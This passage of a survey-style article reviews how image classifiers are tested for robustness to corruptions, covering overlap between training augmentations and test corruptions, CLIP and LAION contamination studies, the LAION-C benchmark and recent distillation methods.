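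The table shows accuracy in percent for a Wide ResNet. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, and the endings -C and C-bar mark corrupted versions of each dataset. The NoisyMix results come from rerunning its original code with somewhat different settings.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | -C | C-bar | TinyImageNet | -C | C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.4 | 48.1 | 46.7 | 62.0 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
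| AugMix | 78.8 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 62.4 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 76.7 | 63.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 36.3 | 38.1 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.0 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| Random Erasing | 80.3 | 48.8 | 52.3 | 64.6 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Random Erasing and noise | 79.0 | 62.4 | 55.9 | 63.9 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| Noisy Feature Mixup and TrivialAugment | 82.3 | 68.3 | 62.5 | 69.9 | 40.0 | 40.4 |
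| NoisyMix | 81.2 | 72.4 | | 67.8 | 40.9 | |
| Synthetic images only added | 80.3 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 73.4 | 33.4 | 39.9 |
| Full method | 82.4 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 73.1 | 49.3 | 44.7 |
| Full method, Random Erasing and noise | 81.3 | 72.9 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 |

The full method raised accuracy by 23 points on the familiar corruptions of CIFAR-100-C and by 15 points, about two thirds as much, on the held-out corruptions of CIFAR-100-C-bar. An older combination pairs TrivialAugment with Noisy Feature Mixup, which blends images and their features and adds noise to both. The new method beat this combination by nearly 3 points on CIFAR-100-C but not on CIFAR-100-C-bar, where it reached 61.6% compared with 62.5% for the older combination.

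On TinyImageNet, the new method was well ahead on both sets. Part of this lead may come from extra data, because the generator for the synthetic images was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so its images could contain information the other methods lacked. Adding synthetic images without stylization raised clean accuracy by 11 points.

Siedel and colleagues also tested the parts separately. On CIFAR-100-C (including the extra corruptions supplied for tuning), style transfer with TrivialAugment reached 70.1% without synthetic images and 71.6% with them. Most of the robustness on this dataset thus came from stylizing and simple edits, which had been available for years.

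The versions that add noise leave out every noise type in the test sets, which satisfies a strict reading of the rule against training on test corruptions. But the exclusion achieves little, since adding noise to Random Erasing still raised accuracy by 13.6 points on CIFAR-100-C and by only 3.6 on CIFAR-100-C-bar. TrivialAugment also retains contrast and brightness operations, which are ImageNet-C corruptions.

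By contrast, Random Erasing, which deletes rectangles from the training images, added 0.7 points on CIFAR-100-C but 5.7 on CIFAR-100-C-bar. The difference is probably due to the pool from which Mintun and colleagues drew their new corruptions, which includes edits that hide parts of the picture.

When trained twice as long, the best versions reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 92.8% and 72.8% for NoisyMix. They scored 88.4% and 64.3% on the C-bar sets, where NoisyMix has no published score. Style transfer during training made each pass through the data two to three times as long, about the same slowdown as NoisyMix with its consistency loss.

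### Results on ImageNet in 2026

*Suppress and Diversify* reports a recent comparison on full-size ImageNet, using networks trained without web-scale data. It adds a third kind of test, 3D Common Corruptions, which Kar and colleagues introduced in 2022. The 12 corruptions in this set take the three-dimensional layout of a scene into account. Kar and colleagues designed them to mimic real-world distortions, whereas Mintun and colleagues selected theirs to be dissimilar from ImageNet-C, so 3D Common Corruptions may be a less independent test.

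The method itself, S&D, does not alter the training images. It works on the filters in the network's first stage:

1. After each of the first five passes through the data, give the network some clean photographs and corrupted copies of them, and measure how similar the filters' outputs are for the two.
2. Keep the set of filters with the best score, which also includes a term that favours later passes.
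3. Discard the less stable half of that set. Fill the gaps with altered copies of the better half, made by shuffling channels and flipping or transposing the filters.
4. Continue with ordinary training.

The table shows results before and after adding S&D to several kinds of training. The last three columns report mCE, and lower is better throughout. All the networks are ResNet-50s except the one in the last row, which is a larger and newer design.

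| Training | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D Common Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.3 → 25.5 | 76.7 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 78.2 | 73.2 → 71.3 |
| AugMix | 23.8 → 25.1 | 72.8 → 68.1 | 74.8 → 75.4 | 70.3 → 68.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 23.3 → 24.7 | 70.3 → 67.7 | 75.5 → 75.7 | 67.5 → 66.3 |
| Mixup | 23.3 → 25.1 | 71.7 → 68.1 | 71.4 → 71.1 | 70.1 → 68.8 |
| Modern recipe | 19.3 → 20.5 | 66.5 → 61.5 | 66.1 → 65.0 | 62.3 → 60.9 |
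| Modern recipe, ConvNeXt-Base | 16.0 → 17.1 | 53.6 → 50.7 | 53.1 → 50.1 | 53.1 → 51.8 |

For the five ResNet-50s, S&D lowered the score by an average of 4.0 points on ImageNet-C, 1.6 on 3D Common Corruptions and 0.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. Combined with AugMix or TrivialAugment, it made ImageNet-C-bar results slightly worse. It also raised clean error by more than a point each time. ConvNeXt-Base, by contrast, gained as much on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C.

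The corrupted copies in the first step are a likely reason. S&D makes them by changing the contrast and adding noise, both of which are ImageNet-C corruptions. The network never trains on these copies, so the method follows the rule as written, but they determine which filters are kept. In a test on ResNet-18, contrast and noise raised ImageNet-C accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 for RandAugment and 0.9 for solarizing. Since RandAugment did almost as well as contrast and noise, the overlap is probably not the only reason.

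This pattern is hard to see in the paper's headline score, which averages four test sets, because two of them use ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. One is ImageNet-C itself, and the other applies the same corruptions to new photographs from ImageNetV2. For AugMix, the reported improvement in the headline score is 2.5 points, but the average over the two sets with other corruptions improved by 0.7.

In the same rows, before S&D, Mixup again gained more on ImageNet-C-bar (8.0 points) than on ImageNet-C (5.0). AugMix gained 4.6 points on ImageNet-C-bar and 3.9 on ImageNet-C, using PyTorch's version, whose default operations overlap with ImageNet-C.

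The largest improvement came from the modern recipe, which was not designed for corruptions. It combines TrivialAugment, Mixup, CutMix, Random Erasing and several other changes with 600 training epochs instead of 90. Compared with ordinary training, it lowered the score by 10.2 points on ImageNet-C, 13.3 on ImageNet-C-bar and 10.9 on 3D Common Corruptions, while clean error fell by 5 points. Some of this gain reflects higher accuracy in general, and longer training contributed an unknown share. Still, a network trained for accuracy with current defaults now starts well ahead of a 2019 baseline with AugMix.

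### How common held-out tests have become

Testing on held-out corruptions is now common but not standard, though this is based on six or seven papers, too few to estimate how often the whole field does it. PixMix, the stylized synthetic images and S&D have published scores on ImageNet-C-bar or its small-image versions. PRIME's main results do not include any such scores, and Erichson and colleagues list ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-P as their ImageNet robustness benchmarks.

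Papers that report held-out scores rarely emphasize them. Siedel and colleagues give accuracy only on the familiar corruptions in their abstract, and they use the original 15 to compare their method with the leaders on RobustBench, a public ranking. A team that wants the top position there has no incentive to prefer a method that does better on other corruptions.

Some recent work still rules out overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions by name alone. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) begin training on heavily blurred images and gradually sharpen them, as a newborn's eyesight improves. They report that this lowers mCE by up to 8.3% on CIFAR-10-C and 4.4% on ImageNet-100-C. They write that Gaussian blur does not conflict with the tests because it isn't among the 15 corruptions. But four of the 15 are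 other kinds of blur, and Vasiljevic and colleagues showed in 2016 that training on one kind of blur can help with others.

After the early phase, Raj and Gandhi continue to blur a fifth of the images until training ends, so that the network doesn't forget them. In total, 36% of the images the network sees in training on CIFAR-10 are blurred. Their test sets contain only the standard corruptions, so the results can't distinguish a general benefit of starting with coarse images from the benefit of having trained on blur.

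## Web-scale training data and prior exposure to the test images, 2021–2026

Researchers who train a model on augmented ImageNet photographs can compare the edits they applied with the test corruptions. They can't do this for a model trained on images collected from the web, because nobody has checked which of the hundreds of millions of pictures are blurred, compressed or drawn. When web-trained models began to score far higher than augmented ImageNet models, researchers had to ask whether the web data already contained the test conditions.

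### The Instagram-pretrained network

The problem had already come up in the 2020 paper that introduced ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion hashtag-labeled Instagram images and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its error on ImageNet-R was 24.2%, compared with 57.5% for the same architecture trained only on ImageNet. Adding both DeepAugment and AugMix to the ImageNet-only training reduced the error only to 47.9%.

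ImageNet's annotators had rejected paintings and drawings, but people post many of them on Instagram. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that, without examining the training images, they were "unable to determine whether ImageNet-R represents an actual distribution shift" for this network. They therefore set its result aside and judged pretraining by ImageNet-21K, which had barely helped a ResNet-50 on renditions. The comparison suggests that the Instagram renditions mattered but doesn't prove it, because the Instagram collection was about 70 times as large as ImageNet-21K.

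### Removing the closest training images

The same doubt soon applied to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers) and learns to place each image's vector close to its caption's. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of short texts such as "a photo of a goldfish" and picks the closest, so it needs no training on ImageNet's labels. One version was 63.4% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 69.2% on the renditions in ImageNet-R. A standard ResNet-50 gets about 76% of the photographs right but only 36% of the renditions.

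OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training images, but researchers have reproduced the model with LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues searched this collection for images that resemble the test images. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP was also more accurate on drawings with a close match in LAION-400M, scoring about 35% on those whose nearest match had a similarity of 0.38 and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

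This correlation doesn't show that the matches caused the higher accuracy, since a drawing that resembles many others may simply be easier to recognize. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the closest images and trained CLIP again from scratch. They measured similarity with an existing CLIP model, as the cosine of the angle between two image vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Write *s*(*t*, *x*) for the similarity of test image *t* and training image *x*. They removed a LAION image *x* if, for any test image *t*,

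$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

where *z* runs over ImageNet's training images. Suppose the closest ImageNet image to a drawing of a goldfish has a similarity of 0.55. A copy of the drawing at 0.98 and another goldfish drawing at 0.70 would both go, but a drawing of a cat at 0.45 would stay. After the pruning, no test image had a closer match in the web data than in ImageNet.

The researchers started from a version of LAION with about 200 million images, which they had already deduplicated, and added ImageNet's training set. The table gives accuracy in percent after pruning for different test sets.

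| LAION images removed | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Those close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Those close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Those close to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the images closest to each test set from CLIP's training data, and accuracy fell by 5.4 points on drawings and 3.4 points on renditions. When they removed the closest images for all six test sets at once, it fell by 6.1 and 5.0 points. These drops were much smaller than CLIP's advantage over ImageNet-trained models. An ImageNet-trained model with 68.3% accuracy on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, while CLIP trained on the pruned data reached 44.8%. They concluded that close matches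 could not be the main explanation for CLIP's advantage, and that CLIP learned more general features from a large and varied dataset.

They also noted that their method left drawings of other animals and objects in the training set, so the model had still learned what drawings look like. Removing an entire style would have required a classifier that could recognize it, and they did not think the boundaries were clear enough to build one fairly.

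### Removing all renditions

A year later, much the same group built such a classifier in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. They trained classifiers on these labels and accepted only images classified with high confidence, so that about 98% of the accepted images in each group belonged there.

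At least 7.9% of the LAION images, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. In the dataset from the earlier experiment, which was pruned for all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions. By these estimates, the earlier pruning removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 57 million images each, varying the share of renditions. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, such as ordinary photographs in ImageNet-R. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five cleaned sets of natural images and seven cleaned sets of renditions.

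| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on them as models trained on a random sample. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it less likely that a larger collection of photographs would close the gap.

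The second row is the best evidence that renditions in the training data caused the difference in accuracy. The models in the first two rows trained on the same number of images from the same source, but replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The random sample is weaker evidence because it differs from the natural images in other ways, since the strict classifier also excluded well over half of LAION as ambiguous.

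The 2024 paper describes its result as a direct challenge to the earlier one, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. CLIP does not need the training images that most resemble each test image, but it performs badly if it has seen almost no renditions. Similarly, the augmentation method AugMix had improved results on motion blur by training on images that only roughly resembled motion-blurred ones.

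The model trained on natural images still recognized some renditions. In another experiment, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. A model trained on drawings is better at classifying them. The results only mean that CLIP's score on ImageNet-R is not evidence that it can handle a style absent from its training data.

### Learning one style from others

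Most web collections contain many styles, so a model could learn from paintings and cartoons how to recognize a sketch. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small CLIP models on photographs and several other kinds of image, controlling which kinds and classes each model saw. The table shows percent accuracy on sketches of the same test classes.

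| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of other classes on the answer list | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches of classes not on the answer list | 36.9 |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles raised the model's accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though it had never trained on images from the sketch collection. So the model generalized to an unfamiliar style, although some of the training styles are fairly close to sketches. Training on sketches of the test classes as well would have added another 14.2 points, so more than half of the possible improvement required examples of the style itself.

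Adding sketches of other classes unexpectedly made results slightly worse when those classes were also possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut of assigning any sketch to one of the classes it had seen as sketches. When they used sketches of classes that weren't possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports this explanation. But the models failed on quick doodles even after training on all the other styles, which Kempf and colleagues attribute to doodles having too few features in common with the rest.

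### LAION-C

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applied the same argument to corruptions rather than renditions. Web images include noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so a web-trained model may score well on ImageNet-C only because it was trained on similar pictures. Li and colleagues built a test from six distortions they expected to be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | Change to the image | Weakest and strongest setting |
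|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Patches of other photographs with a similar average colour replace each tile | 4 by 4 and 28 by 28 tiles |
| Vertical Lines | Short, slightly tilted lines in the local average colour replace the picture | 224 and 60 columns |
| Glitched | Random regions slide sideways and the colour channels drift apart | 4 and 20 regions |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Squares in a 14 by 14 grid become alternately lighter and darker | Changes of 50 and of 150 to 255 brightness levels |
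| Geometric Shapes | Overlapping squares, circles and stars cover the picture | 150 and 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Small patches of other photographs cover the picture | 100 and 1,200 patches |

Each distortion has five strengths. Li and colleagues applied them to 273 ImageNet validation photographs in each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave about 131,000 test images. They set the strongest level so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than guessing. (A vision transformer, or ViT, is a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another.)

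They offer three kinds of evidence that these distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those of ImageNet-C:

- **Searching:** they looked up the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms in LAION and easily found similar images.
- **Difficulty:** many models reached a plateau on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C were lower and varied much more.
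- **Distance between features:** the Fréchet Inception Distance, calculated here with features from a CLIP model, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The search is good evidence that ImageNet-C's corruptions are on the web, but it doesn't show how common they are. The second argument is weaker, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, and Li and colleagues deliberately made the strongest distortions almost impossible. Mintun and colleagues matched ImageNet-C-bar's difficulty to ImageNet-C's before comparing distances, but this comparison has no such control, so greater strength could account for part of the larger distance. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, and Li and colleagues based their glitch effect on a public program for making glitch art. LAION-C's distortions are therefore probably rarer in web data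 than ImageNet-C's, but not entirely absent.

Li and colleagues' case against ImageNet-C is also incomplete because they did not measure how much of a web-trained model's score comes from having seen corruptions. They could have removed noisy and blurred images from LAION and trained again, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues had done with renditions. An earlier result from Mintun and colleagues suggests that exposure isn't the whole explanation. A ResNeXt-101 with weakly supervised pretraining had almost the same error on ImageNet-C-bar as on ImageNet-C, although patterns like those in ImageNet-C-bar are presumably less common in people's photographs than blur.

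### Training on the LAION-C distortions

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models that accept images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, they fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six LAION-C distortions. The model had already been through CLIP training on two billion LAION images and fine-tuning on ImageNet.

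The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest average score. A random guess would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Distortion | ResNet-50 | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned on the distortions | EVA-G | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 | 48.8 | 50.8 | 58.0 |
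| Vertical Lines | 18.8 | 51.2 | 93.6 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | 20.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 71.0 | 78.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 23.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 53.1 | 63.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 21.2 | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 34.3 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 7.0 | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 35.7 |
| **Average** | **19.9** | **57.2** | **87.7** | **67.5** | **47.0** | **55.2** |

Fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions raised ViT-H's average accuracy on them by about 30 points, to 20 points above EVA-G, the best model without such training. Its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The gain shows how misleading a benchmark score can be when nobody knows whether a model was trained on the test distortions. Li and colleagues ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis, and they did not propose the fine-tuning as a way to make models robust.

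The gain on Stickers is uncertain. It is 43 points in the main results, but an appendix with results for each strength gives average accuracies of 45% before fine-tuning and 61% after, a gain of 16 points. The appendix also gives a much lower starting accuracy for Geometric Shapes than the main results do. A separate table covering all models matches the main results before fine-tuning.

The experiment is also some indirect evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar. If ViT-H had already learned to handle Vertical Lines from its two billion web images, another 336,000 images should not have raised its accuracy by 42 points. This reasoning is weaker for Luminance Checkerboard, where its accuracy started at 88.2%.

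### Models and people

The other models' results are the main evidence that exposure alone does not explain robustness. EVA-G was more than three times as accurate as the ResNet-50, although it was not deliberately trained on any of these distortions. It also did better on average than the people in the study.

Nineteen students classified 11,400 images in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, and they received a small bonus for high accuracy. They practised on different distortions so that they couldn't get used to the ones in the test. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The "best person" column therefore combines the best results of different people.

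The best-performing people did slightly better than any listed model on Mosaic and Glitched images, but the models did far better on the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. This is a large change from 2018, when Geirhos and colleagues found that networks did worse than people on distortions the networks had not trained on.

Part of the models' lead may come from clues that people don't use. Stickers covered 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest, and Li and colleagues think some models identified the object from the visible background. The models' mistakes also differed from people's, with agreement of at most about 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

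Training methods can also expose a network to similar distortions in ways that a search of the training images would miss. Li and colleagues suggest that the EVA models handled covered objects well because of masked image modelling, a form of pretraining that hides parts of each image and trains the network to fill them in. The network learns from incomplete objects, even though the masks are not stickers or coloured shapes. Masked image modelling could therefore help on these two distortions for much the same reason that Random Erasing helped on ImageNet-C-bar.

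A high score on LAION-C does not require web-scale data. A mid-sized vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 47.1%, about the same as the average person. A transformer of similar size pretrained on LAION reached only 36.4%, though it divided images into larger patches. Architecture, model size and training method evidently matter as well as the amount of data, and the comparison of 58 existing models can't separate their effects.

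### Augmentation on top of pretraining

If a model's pretraining data already includes corrupted images and many styles, deliberate augmentation may help less. The clearest test would be to fine-tune the same web-scale model with and without an augmentation method and compare the results on held-out distortions. The closest evidence so far comes from Gao and colleagues' 2023 experiments on natural shifts, in which targeted augmentation helped CLIP much less than it helped models without CLIP's pretraining.

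Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026), in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, studied a harder case, in which the model has to work on severely distorted images. They started from a vision transformer pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. Their method works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the pretrained network, a teacher and a student, and keep the teacher fixed.
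2. Give the teacher a clean photograph and the student a distorted copy of it.
3. Train the student to reproduce the teacher's internal description of the whole image and of each patch, as well as the weight that the teacher gives to each patch.
4. Fine-tune the student on distorted photographs with class labels.

The third step resembles AugMix's consistency loss, except that the student must match a fixed description of the clean image, and training uses no labels until the last step.

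The table shows percent accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Contrastive inversion is an earlier method of the same kind that starts from a CLIP model.

| Distortion in training and testing | Fine-tuning only | Contrastive inversion | Distillation and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of pixels hidden | 82.9 | 86.3 | 85.4 |
| 90% of pixels hidden | 78.3 | 83.9 | 81.9 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 87.5 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
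| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 82.6 | 77.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong blur | 87.5 | 84.7 | 89.1 |
| Very strong blur | 80.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Distillation scored 1.3 to 3.9 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the same distortion. Some of this gain may come from the student's 25 extra passes through distorted images. The results show that a better way of using distorted images can still help a pretrained network. Every method in the comparison trained on distorted images, so the results don't measure how much the images themselves help.

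These results are also not evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions. Alexis and colleagues trained a separate network for each type of distortion and tested it on that type, much as Vasiljevic and colleagues had done with blur ten years earlier. The student kept its lead when the distortion was stronger than in training, but they left mixed and unknown distortions to future work. Their network was pretrained on ImageNet, not a web-scale collection. Contrastive inversion, which started from a web-scale model, was better on hidden pixels but worse on noise and blur. It also used a different architecture, so the comparison does not show which kind of pretraining is the better starting point.

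Other recent evidence is limited. *InstructMixup* (2026) reports results for AugMix and PixMix in fine-tuning CLIP and DINOv2, a later version of DINO, to distinguish bird species. The two methods' accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other throughout, but they were measured on ordinary photographs, not corrupted ones.

Augmentation during fine-tuning can also hurt performance. In *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026), researchers adapted a DINO model to outline cells in images. They fine-tuned it with only inversion and brightness changes of up to 5%, because stronger edits lowered performance both on the validation images and on data the model had not been fine-tuned for. However, outlining cells is a different task from classification, and the model's pretraining had already included random crops, blur, solarizing and much larger changes of brightness and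 contrast.
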